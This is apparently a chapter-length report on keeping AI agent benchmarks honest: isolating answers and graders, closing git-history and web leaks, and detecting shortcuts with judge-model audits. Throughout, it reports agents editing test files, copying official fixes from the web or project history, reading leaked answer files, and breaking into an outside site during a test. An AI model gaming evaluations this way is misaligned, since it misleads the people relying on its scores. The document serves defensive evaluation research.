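Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A participant who never looks at the data submits 400 sets of random guesses and sees the score for each. Each set gets about half the labels right, with some slightly above half and others slightly below by chance. The participant reverses all the guesses in the sets that scored below half, so that every set is slightly better than chance on these labels. A majority vote across the sets then gets about 69% of the labels right. On new cases, the participant would still be right only half the time.

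Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* and propose a simple defence. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five percentage points and a first score of about 50%, a random guess would have to reach 55%, which happens less than once in a thousand tries. Nearly all the replies are therefore identical, and the participant can't tell which guesses were slightly better than chance.

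The defence works because the announced score can rise only a limited number of times, at most 20 with this margin, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best announced score grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas it can grow with the square root of that number if the leaderboard returns exact scores.

An agent that makes a real improvement of three points gets no sign that it is on the right track and may abandon a good idea. The guarantee concerns scores that average over many cases, so it gives little protection to a task with one hidden optimum, where the score may not represent any larger set of cases.

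Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) offer another method in *The Reusable Holdout*. An analyst has a public set of data and asks a program questions about a hidden set of the same kind. If the results on the two sets are close, the program returns the public result, which the analyst could have calculated alone. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden result with noise added. The replies depend so little on any single hidden case that the analyst can't fit an answer to those cases.

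The agent can therefore ask very many questions about the hidden set, provided that only a limited number expose a difference between the two sets. This could suit a scientific task in which the agent has plenty of practice data, but not the workshop, where there is only one set of profits and the agent is trying to find exactly those numbers. The method also needs a fairly large hidden set, because the noise would obscure the results from a small one.

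### New cases and late scores

Fresh instances make recovered numbers useless in the next run, but they don't stop an agent from reconstructing the current instance. They also have to be unpredictable. The Core War simulator could produce a new draw for every program, but the agent's code determined the seed, so the agent could choose among the draws. A grader should pick a secret seed after the agent commits to its final submission.

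One *EdgeBench* task, in which an agent had to control a simulated two-legged walker, initially scored every submission on the same episode. An agent scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged only about 12 over 100 others. The developers then changed the grader to use several hidden seeds. This takes more computing time, and an agent may still adapt to the seeds, though more slowly, if they stay the same over hundreds of submissions. Using new seeds for each submission avoids this, but a higher score may then only reflect easier episodes.

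Delaying the scores protects the hidden data only if the agent has to submit its final answer before they arrive. Otherwise, an agent can choose all three test plans in advance, wait for the results, and recover the workshop's profits. It can also make the random guesses in the competition in advance, because they don't depend on earlier scores. But an agent that has to answer before seeing the scores can't learn from them, so the evaluation can't test how well it uses feedback.

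*EdgeBench* gives researchers a record of how an agent's work improved without giving the agent additional feedback. Besides scoring the submissions the agent makes, the grader scores the agent's work at regular intervals and doesn't show it those results.

A final evaluation on unseen cases is the most direct protection against fitting the answer to the grader's replies. The agent can use detailed feedback while it works, then submits one program that the grader runs on new data. The table of fluid-flow answers would fail this test unless the same cases came up again. But the designer needs enough cases to set some aside, and can't keep reusing those cases once agents have seen the results. A final evaluation is also difficult to set up when a task has only one target, such as a particular published analysis.

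The final evaluation should also let the agent use the operations that the claim being tested assumes it has. To test whether a pricing program works without further learning, the grader can run it on new customers without returning any results. To test whether an agent can investigate an unfamiliar workshop, the designer should give it a new workshop with different profits and capacities and let it use the planning tool again.

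## Keeping answers, files and graders out of reach

An agent that can open the grader's files can read the hidden data directly instead of reconstructing it from replies. Suppose the designer of the stock-ordering task keeps the event tape, the costs of the two reference policies, the simulator and the grading script in one folder. The agent can call `place_order` and pay for the two checks. The designer can confirm by reading the code that none of these calls returns the tape.

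The designer then adds a tool that runs Python so the agent can do its own arithmetic. The tape is an ordinary file, so Python can open it. Leaving the tape off the tool list doesn't prevent this, because the list only determines which calls the agent can make. The operating system determines what the code can read, and by default a program can read everything its user account can. Code can also start other programs, connect to other computers and change files, including the grading script. A shell, which runs typed commands, gives the agent the same freedom.

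A designer who gives the agent a shell has to check the whole machine and everything it can connect to, rather than the three kinds of reply that three domain operations would return. NIST also warns that code execution opens many unintended ways to solve a task.

Some tasks don't need such tools. The purchasing agent, for example, could manage with a calculator. But an agent that repairs software has to run code, so the designer should assume it can read anything on its machine and should keep the answers somewhere else.

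### Separate places for the agent and the answers

In a safer version of the stock-ordering task, the agent's code runs in a container that holds only the agent's notes and the weekly reports so far. The simulator and the tape are on a separate server, under a user account that the agent can't use. When the agent calls `place_order`, the container sends the order to the server and gets back only the weekly report. The agent can analyse the report in Python but can't open the tape, because the container has no copy. (Yi and colleagues' Minecraft server also runs the tools on its own side.)

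The grader runs in a third place and calculates the cost from the server's record of the orders. If it used a total that the agent had saved to a file, the agent could save any number. Only the grader needs the costs of the reference policies, so the designer can wait to run those policies until the agent has finished week 26. The costs can't leak before then because they don't exist yet.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) simulates 66 business products, such as Salesforce and Slack, for a fictional company. The agent can get the company's records only through the simulators' server-side tools, and its login works for only one company. The simulators refuse every request to change a record, and an agent that makes such a request fails the test.

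Read-only access is an example of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that answers questions about a company's records only needs to read them. A purchasing agent needs permission to add orders, but not to edit past orders or stock figures. Under the same rule, passwords, access keys and other things people use to build an environment shouldn't remain in the agent's container.

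In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recommend storing the answers where the agent's privileges don't give it access. They use an invented example to show how a container can fail to ensure this. The answers are outside the agent's container, but the agent gets them through the container's connection to the program that manages all containers on that machine. They add that in tests of hacking skill, the environment has to be harder to break into than the target, because otherwise the agent may attack the environment instead.

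Each run should also start from a fresh copy of the environment. In a used copy, an agent may find an earlier agent's notes or submissions, or a file that agent damaged. Copies aren't fully separate if they share a folder or a download cache. Gruenbaum and colleagues can rebuild the same company exactly from its seed for each run. As with the Minecraft worlds, the agent mustn't have the seed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has recorded attempts by agents that failed because of such separation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs, five models edited the test files on one or two tasks each. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. On two hacking benchmarks, some models edited their own copy of the target program, apparently to make it easier to break. This didn't affect the real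 target, which ran on another server.

Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach doesn't help if the grader checks for the wrong thing. In CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, the agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability, and the grader checks the target server for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. CAISI found that several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability or needing access to the grader.

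Strict separation can also cut an agent off from facts it needs. Gruenbaum and colleagues check for this with a program that looks up the facts behind the answers through the agent's own tools. It caught a question that relied on an internal number to match each recorded call to a customer. The tools show only email addresses, so no agent could have used that number to make the match.

### Old versions and leftovers

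Many programming benchmarks use problems whose answers are already public. The SWE-bench family is built from bugs that open-source programmers have fixed. The agent receives the project's code as it was before the fix and must repair the bug, and tests then check the repair. The projects use Git, which records every version of the code. If the designer restores the old files but copies the complete record, the agent's container still holds the later versions, including the fix.

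*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study from the coding-software company Cursor, describes a simple remedy. Before the agent starts, Cursor deletes the record and creates a new one that contains only the current version. It restores the original for scoring, so the tests run as usual.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) of Poolside, which sells AI models, delete only the history outside the current branch, or line of development. This keeps the project's past, which a programmer might well consult to learn why a line was written. But it takes more care, because other labels in the record can also lead to later versions. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the other branches had been removed, but some of these labels remained.

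People who build environments also leave behind files such as setup scripts, downloaded packages and compiled programs. Some of these contain the answer, while others only suggest that an answer exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program that processes data. The environment included a version of jq from after the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and became more inclined to search for the fix than to work one out.

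A designer can avoid many such leftovers by building the environment in one container and copying only the files the agent needs into another. Listing those files is easier than thinking of everything the agent shouldn't find.

### Control of the network

An agent usually needs a network connection to reach its language model, which runs on other computers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes a strict mode for SWE-bench Pro in which the agent can connect only to its model. The programs that prepare the environment and check the result still have internet access.

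This solves one of the problems that Adams and colleagues had when they tried to block GitHub, the site where many of these projects publish their code. They couldn't block it for everything because setup and checking needed it. They also wanted agents to be able to read the code of other projects that the software depends on, which a complete block prevents.

Cursor lets its agents download packages from an approved list of registries, the sites that distribute software, but blocks the rest of the internet. Jain calls this a best-effort control, and it may still leak answers. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to repair a library, had installed the library's newest version, which contained the fix. A registry that offered only versions from before the fix would prevent this.

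### Answers inside the environment

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a secret string. CAISI discovered that agents had found one of these strings in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. CAISI gives no figure for the effect on scores, but an agent that found the string there could solve the exercise without hacking anything.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reported similar behaviour in 2025. On software development and AI research tasks, models sometimes changed the tests or the scoring code, or got access to "an existing implementation or answer that's used to check their work", as NIST quotes it. These attempts often succeeded. Developers have long since replaced the models involved, so the reports matter mainly as early evidence that agents do this without being told to.

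The K2 Team has published more recent figures from running its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The model attempted each task eight times, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the record of every pass alongside the reference solution and flagged 24 passes as exploiting something in the environment.

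| What the agent used | Passes |
|---|---|
| The expected answer, in plain text in a setup or generator script | 8 |
| The fix from the public repository of the project behind the task | 5 |
| Correct results in files that came with the task, such as the project's history or a reference program | 5 |
| The benchmark's own solution and tests, from its public repository | 4 |
| A change to a program that the tests run, or a flaw in a test script | 2 |

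The 24 passes came from only ten tasks. Counting these passes as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In at least 13 of the passes, the answer was already in the environment, and better cleaning would probably have removed most of those answers.

In one flagged attempt, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database but accidentally lost the log it needed. It found the benchmark's solution and another copy of the log online, and used them to recover the data. The recovery was real, but the agent could no longer have done it without outside help. The online repository also revealed how the benchmark's makers had encrypted the log. The environment also contained a GitHub access token, the kind of credential that least privilege is meant to keep out.

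### Answers on the public web

When CAISI searched its older records, it found few cases of models successfully looking up answers. Its tool found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench exercise using an online walkthrough or the published string, and one in which o3 had. Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found two cases in which o3 had read a newer version of the code, and none for the other models. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. NIST also mentions a Scale AI test in which blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

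Jain's figures for newer models are much higher. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor had the problem and the full record of each run, but not the result. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the official fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The auditor classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieved rather than worked out.

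Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

Opus 4.8 lost only 14.1 points, so it could evidently solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. If it had been unable to solve any of them by itself, it would have lost about 55 points (63% of 87.1) and scored about 32%. The K2 Team's method of counting flagged passes as failures would have produced that lower score. The K2 Team's own model might also have lost fewer than 3.3 points in a rerun with the answers removed.

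The restrictions also remove legitimate help, such as online documentation and the project's earlier history. This probably explains little of the drop, because Opus 4.6 did almost as well without that help. A newer model might make better use of documentation, though, so retrieved fixes may not account for all 14.1 points.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual with more models. The table gives some of the results and includes each model's effort setting where Jain states one.

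| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Restricted set-up (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up but only 6.0 points higher in the restricted one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared. Composer 2.5 fell from just above GPT-5.4 to below every other model in the table.

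Opus 4.8 also lost more at higher effort, dropping 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lowest settings and 8.2 to 9.1 at its two highest. This may be partly because a longer run gives an agent more chances to search.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has an interest in how their models look, but its own model had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study more credible. Cursor also recommends its private benchmark over public ones like these, and the results support that recommendation. The sizes of the losses are specific to Cursor's set-up. Its copies of the environments predated a correction by SWE-bench's maintainers that removes later history, and Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt.

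Even the restricted scores may include fixes that a model remembers from training, which isolation does not prevent. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that security tests of Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Composer 2.5 were affected by both leaks from the workspace and recall of fixes that the original projects had published. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security software.

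### Answers supplied by the scaffold

The program around a language model, called the scaffold, writes the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and often prepares files before the model starts. On a public leaderboard, the company that enters an agent usually supplies the scaffold. The scaffold can therefore bring answers into the environment even if the model never looks for them.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers list three cases on their leaderboards:

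- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests during setup. The company said this was an accident. The maintainers removed the entry and invited the company to submit again.
- OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, had encrypted solutions stored inside its program. The maintainers removed it, and the company apologised publicly.
- ForgeCode's agent begins by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution and included it in that file. The maintainers changed those scores to 0.

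The maintainers don't say how much the first two agents gained. If a submitter gives an agent task-specific information, they remove the submitter's whole entry. They are less severe when a model finds a solution by itself, although the effect on the score is the same.

Organisers therefore have to isolate the scaffold as well as the model. They can keep the tests on a separate machine until the scaffold has stopped, which would have prevented the uploaded test folders from helping during the run. This wouldn't detect encrypted solutions inside an agent's program, but new tasks would make those solutions useless. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing run and uses a judge model to look for retrieved solutions.

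### Whether instructions matter more than isolation

Adams and colleagues argue that clear instructions and penalties in training matter more than a locked-down environment once an agent has broad tools. They had tried isolation first. During training, the SWE-bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, and they traced the jump to fixes in the projects' history. After they removed the history, agents searched GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries, though not always successfully.

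Withholding information can lead agents to look for it outside the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents did this mainly to understand the test's scorer rather than to steal its answers, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published.

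Some tasks also need the web. One in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to download a YouTube video, and Adams and colleagues consider web search an important ability to include in an evaluation. In another task, the agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and took inspiration from it. A good programmer might do the same, so evaluators can't use a list of blocked sites to decide whether this was cheating.

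In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives. She wants common standards under which models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests.

The evidence that instructions reduce cheating is thin but fairly consistent. Adams and colleagues told a model that was especially prone to cheating not to use online solutions or copy from other versions of the project. The behaviour became less common but didn't stop. They also mention that the team behind Harbor, a program for running agent evaluations, saw drastic drops in cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after adding similar instructions.

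In a one-week project that BlueDot published, o3 was supposed to train a model but instead got its score by copying or some other exploit in all ten runs. Stating the rules more clearly didn't help. Warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three in ten. The effect is large, but it comes from a single task and an old model. By contrast, Jain reports that cheating attempts increased when Cursor told a model to keep working without stopping.

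An agent that finds the answer in three runs out of ten still does so too often for a reliable measurement. Suppose it solves 20% of its tasks when it works honestly and always succeeds when it finds the answer. If it finds the answer in 30% of runs, it scores 0.7 × 20% + 30% = 44%, more than twice its real success rate. An equally capable model that follows the instructions would score 20%. NIST also notes that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep to the evaluator's intent.

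Abdelnabi and colleagues call constraints on the agent's behaviour "inner protections" and constraints on the environment "outer protections". They think current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. They consider this a mistake in security tests, which measure an agent's ability to get around obstacles.

Poolside's argument is partly right. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had the same access in Cursor's standard set-up, but only the newer model gained much from it, so the effect of a leak depends on the model's behaviour. This is also a good reason to isolate the answers, because the score then depends much less on whether a model looks for them. Adams and colleagues say that there will always be leaked solutions to find as long as the agent has network access. The designer of the stock-ordering task can remove that access, as the K2 Team did for bug repairs.

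Cotra's argument applies mainly to barriers that an agent might break. In most of the recorded cases, the agent didn't have to break one, because the answer was in a file on its own machine or on a public website. Even a much more capable agent can't find a file that doesn't exist. A test should therefore stay protected for longer if the designer calculates the reference costs after the run, or uses problems without a published solution, than if the answers sit outside a container that the agent might escape.

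Where a barrier is necessary, the designer can test it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest instructing an agent to attack the environment and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent hasn't broken in after spending, say, $10,000. The result applies only to agents about as capable as the attacker, so Cotra's six months would be a sensible interval for repeating the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest planting random values where an honest agent has no reason to look, so that finding one in an agent's work shows the agent has been there.

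When a task needs the open web, evaluators have to rely more on instructions and training. Adams and colleagues point out that a written rule is useful even when some agents ignore it. If the prompt says that copying an online solution is cheating, the evaluator can fairly give a zero to any run that copies one.

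## Detecting shortcuts and measuring their effect on scores

The designer of the stock-ordering task may have moved the event tape to another server and cut the network connection, but missed a copy of the tape in a log file. Before releasing the task, the designer can check for such leaks by trying to score without doing the task. Afterwards, the designer can read the records of finished runs.

### Agents that do nothing

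*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent that gives an empty answer to every task. If the agent scores above zero on any task, that task's grader has a flaw.

In the stock-ordering task, such an agent would never order. If it starts without stock and demand averages 20 units a week, it loses about 20 × 26 × $20 = $10,400 on unmet demand. On the tape where the crude rule cost $9,101 and the reference policy $6,932, it should score about −0.6. A positive score would mean the grader is broken. Even a check this simple can catch real faults. Shao and colleagues found a run on the benchmark WildClawBench in which an agent read a book chapter, submitted no summary and got full marks.

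To test whether the withheld information stays hidden, the designer can search for the withheld numbers in everything the agent can read, including the prompt, tool replies and files. An idle agent doesn't test this. The search is easy because the designer knows the numbers, but it misses any that the agent could calculate.

### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, based on past cases of cheating. They also built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to look for the flaws the checklist covers. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark grades its tasks and where the grader relies on something the agent can change. It then lists possible flaws and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way,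 without altering it beforehand, and may use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903 tasks. The scores are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because they come from the benchmarks' own graders. BenchJack found the flaws largely by reading code, and some may be harmless in practice.

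The flaw most similar to a leak of hidden domain data was in NetArena, which tests agents on managing computer networks. In its largest part, the agent writes code to answer questions about a network, such as how many devices of one kind remain after another is removed. NetArena's public repository contained a file with 5,000 questions and their answers. An agent that could read the file could find its question there and copy the answer. Because the file is public, moving the grader to another machine wouldn't help, and the designers would need new questions.

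BenchJack's near-perfect score on NetArena came from a different flaw, in how the grader runs the agent's code. So Wang and colleagues have shown that the answers were available, but they haven't measured how much an agent would gain from them.

MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, took its hidden answers from public datasets. BenchJack recovered the answers for 74 of 75 competitions without opening the private files. Hiding the workshop's dual values while leaving a planning tool that reveals them creates the same problem.

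The audit shows which shortcuts are available, but not how often agents take them. BenchJack reads the grader's code and looks for flaws, while an agent under test may never see that code or may simply do the task. Finding out what agents did requires examining their runs.

### From a suspicious run to a misleading score

In July 2026, Shao and colleagues published HackDetect, a method for examining finished runs. It uses the benchmark's description, the record of the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grader's output. In one of their examples, an agent has to find a fixed sequence of comparisons, called a sorting network, that puts any 16 numbers in order with as few comparisons as possible.

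The first step is to work out what the task was meant to test, what the agent could use, what should have stayed hidden and how the grader scored the result. Here, the agent was supposed to search for a good network.

HackDetect then selects possible evidence from the run, such as a file the agent opened or an unusual score, and records exactly where each item is. It deliberately selects too much at this stage and draws no conclusions. In the example, the task information includes a known best network with 60 comparisons, which is also publicly documented.

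Next, a judge model (GPT-5.5) examines one item at a time and decides whether the benchmark exposed something useful, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The judge can read the saved files but can't run anything. In this case, it called the score misleading because the agent submitted the published network, the record contained no sign of a search, and the grader gave full marks.

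Finally, HackDetect checks the judge's citations. It rejects the finding if a cited event, file or line doesn't exist, or if the records don't connect the exposed information to the submitted work and the credit.

This procedure can show that an agent did not use an available shortcut. In a task about combining database tables quickly, the designers had left the expected results in a folder the agent could read. The agent wrote a program that combined the tables and never used the expected results, so its score is valid. The designers should still remove the folder, because another agent might use it.

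The empty summary is an exception to the rule about use. The agent didn't exploit anything, but its score was misleading because the grader gave it credit even though it had done no work.

### The Mislead gap

To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, Shao and colleagues define the Mislead gap as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Suppose the importer's desk had a `recommend_order` tool, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.00 by copying its suggestions. Sonnet 5 scored 0.26 on that tape without the tool, so the gap would be 0.74. A better agent that scores 0.90 by itself would have a gap of only 0.10 with the same tool. The gap depends on the agent as well as the shortcut, so a small gap doesn't prove that the shortcut is harmless. Scores also vary by chance, so a designer should average several runs with the shortcut and several without it.

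Shao and colleagues report gaps for five cases.

| Case | Gap | How the comparison was made |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an empty summary | 1.00 | The grader rescored the work after a validity check |
| Code placed where a cheating check didn't look | 0.859 | *EdgeBench*'s developers reported both scores |
| Fluid-flow answers recovered from errors | 0.835 | *EdgeBench*'s developers reported both scores |
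| Causes listed before their effects | 0.621 | Researchers built the shortcut as a test |
| Solutions copied from research papers | 0.447 | Runs that copied compared with runs that didn't |

In the fourth case, a program had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects, so the program could rule out half the possible directions without analysing the data. Its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes this leak.

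The last gap is less certain than the others. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. But the agents chose whether to copy, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. A cleaner comparison would rerun the same agents without access to the papers. Cursor did a similar test on SWE-bench Pro by sealing off the official fixes, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14.1 points. That drop, 0.141 across the whole benchmark, is much smaller than any of these five gaps.

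### Why two-thirds is not a general rate

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, and in 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks. These figures measure different things, as the table shows for some of the benchmarks, so they don't establish that most agent scores are false.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | With evidence of a shortcut | What the audit covered |
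|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Passing runs by two models |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | One run for each task; counts unused shortcuts too |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Runs chosen because they looked suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Runs chosen because they looked suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% | Runs not preselected as suspicious |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% | Runs not preselected as suspicious |

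Of 960 Frontier Science runs, 494 passed, and 331 of those showed evidence of a shortcut, or 34% of all attempts. In AutoLab, 24 of 36 tasks had a shortcut, but some agents ignored it, as in the database example. In five benchmarks, none of the 820 audited runs showed evidence of a shortcut.

Even results for the same benchmark can differ greatly. The 10.8% for SWE-bench Pro comes mainly from runs by Opus 4.8, yet Cursor's auditor classified 63% of that model's successful repairs as retrieved. The agents probably had different access to the web and to the projects' history, and the auditors used different criteria. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the set-up and the criteria used.

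### Grading leaks from 0 to 3

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues also use language models to read finished runs, but they grade how serious a problem is. One of their four scanners looks for access to the answer, and the others look for broken tools, guessable answers and unclear answer formats. A grade of 0 means no evidence, 1 means inconclusive evidence, 2 means a clear violation that doesn't seem to affect the test's validity, and 3 means a clear violation that affects whether the agent passes.

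The scanner found a leak in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published research. One task asks for the labels of two lines in a plot. GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs to produce the plot, but it read the labels in the plotting code instead. The scanner and a human grader both gave this a 3. Hiding the plot wouldn't have helped, because the labels are also in the code, which the agent needs to do the task. The designers could instead ask about something that only appears after the programs have run, such as where the lines cross.

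The scanner did badly on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, where it flagged almost every run. Agents in that benchmark are supposed to find protected information, so searching for secrets is part of the task. HackDetect's first step might prevent such mistakes by telling the judge what each task was meant to withhold, but nobody seems to have tested this on CVE-Bench.

### Passes that agents did not earn

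In a September 2026 study, Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five sets of tasks. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the intended ability. An unearned pass also counts as a violation if the record shows a specific way of cheating, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade.

Luo and colleagues distinguish weak graders from agents that exploit them. In one run, an agent claimed that an article placed an artwork at number 17 on a list, although the page it had retrieved contained only the introduction. The grader passed it. Luo and colleagues call this pass unearned, but not a violation, because there is no evidence that the agent made the claim to exploit the grader.

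The same run can therefore get different labels in the three studies. If an agent opens a file of answers but solves the task without using them, Shao and colleagues wouldn't call its score misleading, while Mohl and colleagues would probably give the run a 2. If an empty answer gets full marks, Shao and colleagues would call the score misleading, but Luo and colleagues wouldn't call the run a violation if the agent did nothing deliberate.

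On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose sharply between model generations and then fell. The table includes only tasks that every model in the same comparison passed, and a task counts as having a violation if any passing attempt contained one.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
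| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The newest models may be less inclined to look for answers, or may have had less opportunity to do so. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to the network and the projects' history, so they don't attribute the fall to better behaviour.

Counting only passes also complicates the comparison, because a task drops out of a model's total if the model stops copying a fix and then fails. But this explains little of the fall in violations from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had violations in 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

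### How reliable the judges are

All three studies compared their judge models with people.

| Study | Runs in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 53 from Frontier Science | The judge found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones |
| Mohl and colleagues, answer access | 333 | GPT-5.4 found 70% of violations and cleared 84% of clean runs; Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42% and cleared 95% |
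| Luo and colleagues | 39 | The judges matched all 31 labels on which two people agreed |

In the first comparison, 29 of the 31 flagged runs were real cases of copying, a precision of 94%. But most of the runs in that sample involved copying. If only 50 of 1,000 runs used a shortcut and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would correctly flag about 38 runs and wrongly flag about 158 of the other 950, so four in five flags would be false. HackDetect found nothing in 820 runs, so the rate of false alarms must be much lower on some benchmarks. It is probably easier to see that an agent opened a forbidden file than to tell a copied derivation from an original one.

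False alarms were common in the second comparison. The reported scores imply that people confirmed only about 39% of GPT-5.4's flags and 62% of Sonnet 4.6's. People should therefore check a flag before removing a score because of it.

Luo and colleagues try to reduce errors by using a second judge to challenge the first. If the first judge accepts a pass, the second looks for a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge finds a pass unearned, the second checks whether the evidence supports that finding. Another model resolves disagreements. This procedure changed 7.9% of the labels.

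The perfect match with 31 human labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out the eight runs on which the two people disagreed, which are likely the hardest. One person was also consistently stricter, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as cheating. In Mohl and colleagues' study, the graders could see the scanner's output while they worked, which may have made their labels agree with it more often.

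A judge that misses some violations can still help show that they are rare, if it reads enough runs. Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation and the judge detects half of them. Each run has a 2.5% chance of being flagged, so the chance of no flags in 120 runs is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest about 120 unflagged runs to rule out a violation rate above 5%. A person who detects 80% of violations needs about 75.

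### Testing a repair

After finding a leak, a designer can close it and repeat the action that exposed it. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks in their audit, which stopped nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the agent fairly separate from the grader. Three rounds of repairs and new attacks brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Small repairs usually failed where the agent and the grader shared an environment, and the designers would have to separate the two.

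Luo and colleagues tested repairs on three tasks, with similar results. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had copied the official fix from the project's history, so the repair had to remove the fix from the history in the container the agent used. The task's settings also named the fix, but deleting that setting would have had no effect because the program that runs the benchmark ignored it.

In another SWE-bench Pro task, a repair blocked the recorded route through the history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. Repeating the old action failed and so did not reveal this leak, but one of seven new attempts read the copy. After the copy was removed, none of the next attempts reached the hidden material, and one passed legitimately. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because if each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leak, seven more attempts will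 all miss it about a third of the time.

A repair can also make a task too hard. In the third task, agents had to reconstruct a description of a robot arm from its 3D parts, and three models had downloaded the description from different websites. Blocking those sites would have left others open, so the repair blocked the internet entirely. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed. That pass shows that the task can be solved without downloading the description. If every attempt had failed, the designer couldn't have told whether the repair had removed only the shortcut or also something the agents needed.

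### What a run record cannot show

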